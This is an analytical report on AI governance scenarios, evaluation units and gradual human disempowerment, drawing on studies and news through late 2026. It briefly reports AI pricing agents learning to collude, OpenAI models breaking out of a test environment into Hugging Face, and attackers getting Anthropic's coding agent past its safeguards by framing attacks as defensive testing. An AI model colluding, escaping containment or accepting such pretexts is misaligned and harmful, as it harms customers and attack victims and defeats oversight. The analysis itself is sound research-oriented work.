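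A real split requires each side to produce enough chips for its clients, and those clients to accept a single supplier. Export controls on chips and rules on who may host a service would restrict the spread of assistants most. The clearest signs of a split would be large exports of Chinese AI chips and contracts that forbid a buyer from using the other side's models.

China seems to be buying fewer American chips than it could. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he guessed was "many years behind". Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as harmless to Nvidia and effective against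 China, but his claim fits DeepSeek's plan to train on Huawei's chips.

Most other countries still use products from both sides. As long as Huawei is short of chips, China's bloc can offer models but little hardware to run them on.

The United States could also weaken its own bloc. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he meant it literally, the policy would conflict with his administration's recent deal for American-operated sites in Qatar. Client states would have to send their data to the United States or find another host.

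The two economies also depend on each other, which would make a clean break expensive. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Beijing responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and many other products. Both sides then shelved their measures, which they would not have needed to do if they had been two self-sufficient blocs.

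### Cheap and open models outrun the controls

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the June order helped open-weight models, because it reminded foreign customers that Washington could cut off their access to closed ones. If they are right, controls will matter less as cheaper open-weight models match the best models of a few months earlier.

This scenario requires developers to keep publishing the weights of strong models and to improve efficiency faster than governments can tighten the rules. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want strict limits on compute but concede that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold outdated. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, well below the thresholds in California's law and China's draft.

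The remaining constraint is the hardware needed to run the largest models, especially as agents. The scenario therefore predicts not only a short lag on benchmarks, but also that open models will catch up on the hardest tasks and that independent hosting companies will be able to rent enough chips to serve them.

So far the evidence is good for ordinary work, where the best open models are only a few months behind, but poor for the hardest tasks, such as the most serious browser attacks, where Kimi K3 never succeeded. China's draft export rules are a more immediate threat, since nearly all the leading open models come from Chinese companies. If Beijing makes the promised automatic licences slow or selective, cheap models will keep spreading but will fall further behind.

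Openness could also slow progress at the frontier. Gan calculates that if every lab published its findings immediately, no company could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, releases come with a lag, and companies keep much of their research private. A four-month lead can still be worth billions of dollars in sales, so partial openness is unlikely to end the race.

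### Institutions absorb assistants slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and they think each stage has its own speed limit. The limits are strictest where mistakes would do serious harm. They point out that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

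The argument assumes that companies, hospitals and courts will keep control over where they use AI, and that better models can't simply work around them. If so, the constraints that limit its use are local, such as product approval, staff training, liability and badly kept records. Access to AI will probably spread quickly, but these institutions will come to rely on it slowly.

Much of the evidence fits this scenario, including the need for coaching at Penda and the fact that most companies have not reported any effect on profit. The share of American firms using AI rose by about half a percentage point a month between November 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, half of them will be using it in early 2031. They may get there sooner, because adoption of new technology often speeds up in the middle, but the measure includes firms that use AI only a little.

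Software companies such as Meta are the main counterexample to slow adoption, since coding agents don't need approval from a hospital or regulator. If agents learn to do whole jobs, new companies could also be built around them and take business from slower ones, which would shorten the delay even if no old institution changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than try to stop AI from spreading. This is a demanding policy for defence against hacking, because attackers can adopt a new model in a day, faster than the hospitals they attack can.

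### States license or pace the frontier

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes regulating frontier AI the way states regulate nuclear technology. Companies would first have to tell their government about large training runs. Later they might have to show that a run was acceptably safe, or get approval for it, and regulators could also decide whether the finished model may be released. Auditors would check how large data centres use their chips. An International AI Agency would monitor the national regimes, and only countries with a certified regime could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models in a joint project.

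The reward for joining Belfield's agreement is access to chips. He assumes that better AI will keep requiring more compute, and accepts that the plan becomes much less attractive if algorithms improve greatly or developers learn to train across scattered sites. The agreement would also burden countries that train no AI models. Kenya can import an H100 without a licence today, but under the agreement it would need a certified regime first.

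Al Ramiah and colleagues go further, calling for a global "pause button". Chips would have built-in limits on the size of a training run or would stop working without a periodic licence. A registry would track the chips, and governments could set production quotas. They admit that some of the hardware is not ready and don't assume that the political will exists.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a gentler approach in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and eventually global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

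Gan shows why the coordination matters most. In the model, when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't solve this problem, because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

Slowing the frontier would also take a deep cut in the compute spent on it. In Gan's example, each company spends half its compute on making models more capable. If all of them halved that share, the takeoff period would last only 22 months instead of 18, because their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. By the same formula, extending the period to 69 months would require cutting the share from 50 per cent to about 0.06 per cent, which is close to a halt. The freed compute could go to customers.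 With 5 per cent reserved for safety research, even halving the capability share would raise the customers' share from 45 to 70 per cent. A pacing agreement could therefore make existing assistants cheaper and more plentiful while delaying the next ones.

In this scenario, developers need a licence before they can train or release a model. The signs would be a published limit, inspectors with access to data centres, and eventually a government refusing to permit a large training run. Talks between the United States and China have produced nothing like this.

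At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November. Trump added that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent went further on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

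The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on remote access to chips. In its account of the meeting, China called for coordination on AI risks and for human control of the technology, but didn't mention chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the incident channel as still an agreement in principle, with unclear scope. On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although CNA notes that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

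After the trip, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor such an agreement. KJZZ reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

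An incident channel is still useful. It could stop one side from mistaking an escaped agent for an attack, and it lets both sides share news of failures without revealing how capable their models are. Knowing each other's capabilities makes the 2013 race more dangerous. But the channel doesn't license or slow anything, and even the talks are fragile. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over diverted Nvidia chips had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because Beijing no longer knew whom to talk to in Washington.

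Relations cooled again in the following weeks. Three US government bodies warned that companies complying with American export controls could lose their assets in China, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

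Pressure for limits may come from Congress instead. In late November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and now leads AI at Meta, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA. Her party will control both chambers from January, but one member's support is far from enough to pass a law, and Trump could veto it.

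### One capability, five timetables

Suppose a developer releases a model that can handle a hospital's billing from start to finish. At the lag Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, an open-weight model can do the same about four months later.

The price falls as well. If it drops by a factor of d each year, it reaches a tenth of the original after 12 × log 10 / log d months, or 12 months for a tenfold annual fall and about 17 months for a fivefold one. These are cautious rates, close to or below the slowest that Epoch AI found. If hospitals wait for the lower price and then need two years to test the model, get approval and retrain their staff, they come to rely on it between months 36 and 41.

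Each scenario changes a different term. The dates below are an illustration with invented delays, not a forecast.

| Scenario | Assumed change | General release | Open-weight equivalent | A tenth of the price | Hospitals rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 0 | 4 | 12–17 | 36–41 |
| Rationing | Approved customers only for a year | 12 | 16 | 24–29 | 48–53 |
| Two blocs, for a client of China | Seven-month wait for a Chinese model, with open weights | 7 | 7 | 19–24 | 43–48 |
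| Open models outrun controls | Two-month lag, prices fall 30 times a year | 0 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Slow institutions | Ten years to adopt instead of two | 0 | 4 | 12–17 | 132–137 |
| Licensing | Six-month review before release | 6 | 10 | 18–23 | 42–47 |

The rationing row assumes nobody else builds an equal model during the year, which is doubtful when several companies are close in capability. In the two-bloc row, clients of the United States would still get the model at month 0 but lose the Chinese open-weight version. The licensing row shows only the delay to this model, while a pacing agreement would mostly delay the next one.

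With these numbers, the controls move the hospitals' date by about a year at most, while slow adoption moves it by eight years. That comparison depends on the assumed ten-year adoption period, but even a two-year period is longer than any of the other delays. If the new capability were hacking instead of billing, criminals, who don't have to go through hospital procurement, could run an unguarded copy from month 4. A hospital might not rely on the same capability for its defence until three years after release. A year of rationing would do little for defenders unless they used it to prepare.

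### Telling the scenarios apart

The scenarios can overlap because they concern different models and different users. Slow institutions could accompany any of the others. Rationing and open models already coexist, with vetted access for hacking and free downloads for ordinary work. China's open models are also the best thing its bloc can offer, at least while Beijing lets companies publish them. Open models and licensing are the hardest to combine, since a government can't enforce licence conditions once the weights are public.

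| Scenario | Would support it | Would count against it | Can hold together with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing | Approved-customer lists spread beyond hacking, and outside testers see much stronger models than the public can buy | Developers sell their best models to everyone within weeks | Slow institutions, licensing, two blocs |
| Two blocs | Huawei exports AI chips in large numbers, and contracts ban the other side's models | Countries keep running Chinese models on American chips | Slow institutions, rationing, open models inside a bloc |
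| Open models outrun controls | Open models match the hardest closed-model results within four months, and hosting companies can rent enough chips | China delays or refuses licences for its best weights | Slow institutions, rationing of a few dangerous abilities |
| Slow institutions | Cheap, capable agents are on sale for years while most firms report little gain | New or reorganised firms hand whole functions to agents within a year or two | All the others |
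| Licensing or pacing | A published limit, inspections and a refused training run | More hotlines and audits without any limit on training or speed | Slow institutions, rationing |

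## Whether to study the model or the whole socio-technical system

In the hospital billing example, the model existed from month 0, but hospitals did not rely on it for at least two and a half years. A health minister would have learned little from a test of the model alone about when anything would change. The minister could also examine the product built around the model, the people who use it, the hospital that employs them, or the wider incentives and rules. The widest of these is a *socio-technical system*, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it has its effects.

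In Penda's randomised trial, experts approved of most of the tool's advice but only a minority of the officers' responses, and patients did not clearly recover more often. An evaluator who had looked only at the advice might have recommended the tool to clinics across Kenya.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Computer scientists learn to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit fails when the goal is social, such as fairness. Their main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge sees the prediction and decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. A developer's guarantee that the software treats two racial groups equally can't cover what the judge does.

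Suppose the software recommends release for 70 of every 100 defendants in both groups. The judge accepts every recommendation for the first group but overrules a fifth of the release recommendations for the second. Then 70 of every 100 defendants in the first group go free, compared with 56 of every 100 in the second. The software still passes its fairness test, although the court treats the groups differently.

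Selbst and colleagues call this the *framing trap* and describe four more. One is to assume that a tool that works in one place will work in another. French generators and light bulbs failed in West Africa because their designers hadn't considered how villages would share a generator or pay for power. Another is to overlook how a tool can change the people around it. When two otherwise identical hospitals got CT scanners, radiologists and technicians made the machines part of an existing struggle over authority. The other two traps are to assume that a formula can settle what fairness means, and to overlook that the best solution may involve no new technology.

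This work predates ChatGPT and concerns software that scores people. The framing trap also applies to assistants, since a clinical officer can overrule AI Consult much as a judge can overrule a score. Moving an assistant to a new setting may be easier than moving scoring software, because users can explain their circumstances to it, though Penda still had to adjust the warnings for its staff.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluation into three levels. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, use the same levels and propose who should take the lead at each. For misinformation, the division looks like this:

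| Level | What an evaluator asks | Who takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the model produce false statements? | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | Do users believe them, and do warning labels help? | The company that builds the product |
| Systemic impact | Do people lose trust in shared sources of news? | Public bodies and others with specialist knowledge |

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the safety tests they knew of in October 2023 and found that most were at the capability level. Weidinger also led the evaluation chapter in the 2024 work, and both works come mainly from Google DeepMind, so they count as one line of argument. The division also suits developers, because it would leave the hardest level mainly to others.

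### When agents deal with each other

Studying the whole system can reveal a danger that no test of a single agent would find. Suppose two companies make the same product and each lets an AI agent set its output. The price is 100 minus the total output, and production costs nothing. If each agent chooses the most profitable output given the other's choice, each makes 33.3 units and the price is 33.3. If both agents learn to hold output down to 25, the price rises to 50 and each company's profit rises from 1,111 to 1,250. Customers then pay 50 per cent more per unit, although each agent has done what its owner wanted.

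*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that agents can collude in this way even if each one passes its safety tests. It proposes rules that apply while agents are running, so that safety doesn't depend on training alone.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to ability in *Distributional AGI Safety*. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends and a coordinator writes a report none of them could have produced alone. They suggest that AI able to do any task people routinely do could first appear in such a network. It might develop too gradually for a fixed threshold to catch, so they want evaluators to track what groups of agents can do over time. The paper includes no experiment to show how likely such AI is to emerge this way.

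*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists institutions for agents, such as reputation and contracting systems, among the field's research needs. It says it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt fast enough.

### How the unit changes the result

Software is a good place to measure the difference because programmers leave a record at each stage of their work. For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their use of AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately.

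The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Output, where 1 means no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a shared project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
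| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

An evaluator would report a gain of 180 per cent by counting commits but only 30 per cent by counting releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any.

They explain the shrinking gains with a model of bottlenecks. If AI multiplies output at one stage by A, and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, output there grows by a factor of

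[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort, such as review. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, 2.8 times as much code raises output at the next stage by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

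The study wasn't randomised, so some developers may have adopted AI just as they were about to become busier. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and they found no difference in trends before adoption. But they measured only public projects, and the marketplaces leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the new code may go. They also can't tell whether the new apps are poor or just need more time to find users.

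Biology shows a similar gap between how well models do on tests and what people can do with their help. Leading models outperform experts on some written tests, which has raised fears that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

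Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

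The AI group did get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added later, they estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best reading is therefore that those models gave those beginners modest help. Today's models are much stronger, and a trained biologist might get more out of them. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate, simplified tasks, so a real project would have been harder.

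In both studies the effect was smaller at the wider level, but the pricing agents show that it can also be larger.

### Reasons to keep to the model

Engineers can run the same test on two models in an afternoon, and others can repeat it, but researchers can't observe the same country over the same period both with and without assistants. A system that includes culture, incentives and law also has no obvious boundary, so a researcher can explain away any awkward result by adding another factor. Weidinger and colleagues concede that systemic effects are often difficult to assess.

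Selbst and colleagues recommend a boundary that contains at least one technical and one social element, and want evaluators to state which parts they covered. Hong's trial drew such a boundary around models and beginners, and Penda's drew one around a tool, officers and patients. Other researchers could repeat either trial. This approach suits a laboratory or a clinic, but claims about a whole society remain much harder to test.

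Studying the whole system can also give everyone an excuse. After a wrong diagnosis, the developer can blame the clinic's training, the clinic can blame the software, and both can blame the ministry that approved it. Gabriel and colleagues try to prevent this by assigning a lead evaluator to each of three levels. But they also say that everyone shares some responsibility for all three, which brings back part of the problem, and nobody has to accept the role they propose.

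Studying only the model can also hide who is responsible for a failure. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, much of the press said they had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this description drew attention away from the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment.

Open weights give a better reason to test the model by itself. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets its abilities without a hospital's procedures or an API's filters. An evaluator judging the worst case should therefore assume a skilled user and no safeguards.

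Even a closed model's safeguards can fail. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The group had presented the attacks as defensive testing, and the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

Woodward and Rogoyski reply that much of the near-term risk depends on how people deploy and contain models. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, the attackers had to check the AI's output for invented results, and the AI-run attacks seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems. This reply is more convincing for biology than for hacking, because an agent needs a person to grow cells but can break into a network by itself. No country can count on all its hospitals to have patched their systems, either. Tests of the model alone therefore deserve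 more weight for hacking than for biology.

Finally, regulators need something they can measure. If a law simply banned "harm to society", a company could not tell whether it was complying. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that regulators like compute because large training runs need facilities that are hard to hide, governments can deny people chips, and anyone can compare numbers of operations.

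Regulators can use a measurable threshold to decide which models need closer examination, but the threshold doesn't replace that examination. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and then requires the provider to assess and reduce that risk. However, Ansari points out that regulators depend on companies' own figures. The threshold also becomes outdated. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶, but if training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, it will grow by the same factor of ten in about 17 months.

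### What each law measures

Governments already use several units, often for the same model.

| Unit | Where the law uses it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | US export controls | What the buyer runs on the chips, and how efficiently |
| Training operations | EU AI Act, California's frontier law, China's draft | Gains from better data or from learning from a stronger model's answers |
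| Parameters | China's draft | Small models that perform well |
| Number of users | EU Digital Services Act | A few users whose decisions affect many people |
| End use | EU high-risk rules, Illinois's therapy ban | People who use a general chatbot for the same purpose |
| Recipient | US order of June 2026, ownership tests for chips | What an approved recipient does with the chips or model |

Suppose a ministry in an EU country uses an assistant based on Apertus, the Swiss open model, to settle benefit claims. The model falls below the EU's training threshold and far below the parameter limit in China's draft. The assistant runs on one server and only a few hundred officials use it, but their decisions affect every claimant.

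End use is the only unit in the table that would single out this system for special scrutiny, and the EU's rules for such uses don't apply until December 2027. End use is also hard to check. An inspector can examine the ministry's official system but would struggle to find out which officials paste claims into an ordinary chatbot.

### Choosing the unit by the question

A sensible rule is to study the smallest system that contains the proposed change, the result of interest, and anything that could plausibly break the link between them. If the concern is deliberate misuse, the evaluator should leave out any safeguard that an attacker could remove.

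Suppose BIS must decide whether to let a Malaysian data centre rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, and it wants to delay the developer's next frontier model. Those chips alone would need decades to train such a model, but a refusal could still delay it, because the developer could use the rented chips to serve customers and free other chips for training. BIS therefore has to consider all the compute the developer owns or rents, which of its chips can work together on one training run, and how efficiently it trains.

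BIS can ignore how quickly Chinese hospitals adopt assistants, because that would hardly change when the next model arrives. If it aimed instead to limit China's military power, it would also have to consider what the army could do with the models and chips it already has.

Suppose Kenya's health ministry is deciding whether to pay for AI Consult in public clinics so that more patients recover. Clinical officers may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, so a higher score for the model on a medical exam would not settle the question. The ministry has to study the officers, their coaching and the clinics' record systems along with the model. It could randomly give some clinics the tool with coaching, others the tool alone and others neither, and then compare how many patients recover.

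The ministry can ignore American export law in that trial as long as the service keeps running, but it would need to consider that law before deciding to depend on the service for ten years. The trial would also miss one risk of national use. If every clinic relied on the same model, officers across the country could get the same wrong advice on the same day after a faulty update.

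## How delegated decisions could add up to a loss of human control

If a faulty update to an AI assistant gave clinics across Kenya the same wrong advice, the health ministry could restore the previous version. The ministry would have a harder problem if the assistant worked so well for twenty years that nobody learned to diagnose without it. *Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over society without any sudden takeover, through many such steps in which AI replaces them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* and argued that even small, steady improvements in AI could lead to this outcome.

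### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. This dependence may give people more influence than visible actions such as voting and boycotts. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Most companies therefore have to pay workers and please customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and even a dictator needs guards. Ideas need human attention to spread, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

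The best evidence for this premise comes from *rentier states*, which get their money from sources such as oil instead of their citizens' taxes. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit says that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they rely less on their citizens. Norway is an exception, and it was a democracy before it found oil. Established institutions can apparently survive when a state needs its taxpayers less, although Norway still needs its citizens' work.

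The next premise is that AI could become a cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the new tasks as well. A company can copy a trained model for the price of the computing power, but each new employee takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people, while software has few equivalent costs. Today's AI is not good enough for this premise to hold generally, since even OpenAI's agents fail at most of the company's longer research tasks.

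Competition then rewards whoever replaces people with machines. CBS News imagines a hammer manufacturer whose owner has known the staff for years and doesn't want to dismiss them. A competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers, and because most customers don't care who made their hammers, the owner has to do the same or close. Expectations can speed this up, because few students will spend years learning a trade they expect AI to take over. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes similar pressure inside public institutions, where officials come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it.

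Once institutions need people less, people lose influence, though not necessarily income. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. People would be twice as rich but decide what happens in only a fifth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In the *absolute* form, people can't get basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Much more would have to go wrong for this to happen, since people with a fifth of a far larger economy could normally afford those necessities.

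Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Fixing one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Automated police could remove another check on the state, the risk that officers will refuse an order. The argument depends heavily on governments becoming less reliant on their citizens, because otherwise voters could use the state to protect their place in the economy.

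### Takeover, collapse and slow loss

In a sudden takeover, an AI system with its own goals deceives or overpowers the people in charge, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did what its user asked. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route, *accumulative* risk, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, lost jobs and other smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment needs no such shock and could continue while the economy booms. Backup systems and emergency plans would help against a collapse, but they would do little to keep people influential in an economy that runs well without them.

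Kulveit and colleagues credit several earlier writers. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure. In 2023 Critch and Russell described a "production web", in which automated companies prefer to deal with each other because it is faster, until none of them has a reason to protect people. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that risk in the 2030s. His estimate is a personal judgement, and no existing data could support so exact a number.

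### How quickly delegation could spread

Suppose organisations that leave most of their decisions to AI produce 10 per cent of the world's output and grow 5 per cent a year faster than the rest. The others produce nine times as much at the start. The ratio between the two groups changes by a factor of 1.05 each year, so the delegating organisations produce half of all output after

log 9 / log 1.05 ≈ 45 years.

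If they grow 20 per cent a year faster, they need only about 12 years. Going from 50 to 90 per cent takes another 12 years or so.

This calculation assumes that the advantage never changes, that no organisation switches from one group to the other and that delegation doesn't cause extra failures. Changing those assumptions, again with invented rates, changes the result a great deal:

| Assumption | Years from 10 to 50 per cent |
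|---|---|
| Delegating organisations grow 5 per cent a year faster | 45 |
| They grow 20 per cent a year faster | 12 |
| 5 per cent faster, and 5 per cent of the rest copy them each year | 9 |
| The same, but countries with half of all output forbid delegation | 18 |
| Required human review cuts the advantage from 5 to 2 per cent | 111 |
| 5 per cent faster, but failures destroy 4 per cent of their output each year | 276 |

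Imitation has the largest effect on how fast delegation spreads. If 5 per cent of the remaining organisations switched to delegation each year, delegating organisations would produce half of output in under 12 years, even if they grew no faster than the others. Serious failures could stop the spread, because the delegating organisations' share would shrink if failures destroyed 5 per cent of their output each year. A ban covering half the world economy would only double the time to reach half of output, because delegating organisations elsewhere would keep growing.

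Nobody has measured a growth advantage of this kind. Most companies have yet to report any effect of AI on their profits, so even 5 per cent may be too high for now. Output is also a crude measure of control. A company could leave most daily decisions to AI while its directors still chose what to produce and whether to keep using the AI.

### What the supply of assistants changes

When a few companies supply the assistants, users lose influence to those companies and to the governments that can give the companies orders. The US order of June 2026 was an open example. A supplier can also affect decisions less visibly. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, describes *agenda control*, in which people still choose but AI determines which options they see. If millions of people used the same assistant, one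 change to it could narrow the options for all of them.

It is therefore fairly certain that concentrated supply weakens users. But humans as a whole would lose control only if company directors and officials delegated their own decisions too. Concentration also helps voters, because their governments need to regulate only a handful of companies.

Rivalry pushes more directly towards disempowerment, because it puts whoever keeps slow human review at a disadvantage. An army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't, and a network defender who waits for human approval may lose to automated attacks. This pressure is clear where speed decides the outcome, but much less certain in hospitals and courts, where people may prefer a service because a human is responsible for it, and where some laws, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy, require a human.

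Wide access to AI assistants could strengthen human control or weaken it. With a cheap assistant, a tenant could challenge a landlord's lawyer and a small ministry could check a supplier's claims. But people can also come to depend on the assistant. A ministry that runs the Swiss model Apertus on its own chips is safe from a foreign order to cut off access, yet its staff can still forget how to judge a benefit claim. A secure supply may even remove the ministry's reason to keep them in practice. The June interruption didn't test whether people could still manage without an assistant, because Anthropic's customers still had its older models.

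In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude that neither concentrated nor wide access to AI is automatically safe. There is no good evidence yet on whether wide access spreads more power or more dependence.

### Would people accept it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues account for how societies react to new technology. In their scenarios, each loss makes the next more likely and meets little resistance. But people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers rioted against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The workers threatened by AI today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects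 countries to diverge, because the European Union has stronger social protection than the United States and China's Communist Party controls deployment more tightly.

He uses *social singularity* to mean the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes politics enough to redirect the technology. A warning of disempowerment could then help prevent it. There are already modest signs of such a reaction in American politics, where concern about AI helped the Democrats win Congress in November 2026.

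The criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues propose regulation and taxes and believe that people can still intervene. But it does weaken their claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent, since a loss of control in one country need not spread to all the others.

But the machine-breakers mostly lost. Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Strikes also work only while employers need the workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, protest will become less effective as people lose their leverage, so it will work best early on, when many see little reason for it. Jedlička's critique makes a smooth decline less plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of his alternatives are, so it doesn't show what would happen instead.

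### Loyal assistants, legal rights and a way back

An assistant that faithfully served its user could help people defend their interests by explaining a new law, spotting manipulation or helping thousands of people organise. Kulveit and colleagues like the idea of AI delegates that represent people in this way, but they argue that loyal assistants aren't enough to make society serve people. A company's assistant, for example, would be just as loyal when it helped the company replace its staff.

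*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested a small version of this problem in simulated worlds that an assistant and its user shared with a bystander. When a highly capable assistant inferred the user's goal and pursued it, the bystander lost power over events in 96 per cent of the worlds. When the assistant instead tried to increase the user's power to act, the bystander lost power in 27 per cent. The worlds were simple grids, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often real assistants harm third parties. They suggest, though, that developers can reduce the harm by changing what an assistant aims for.

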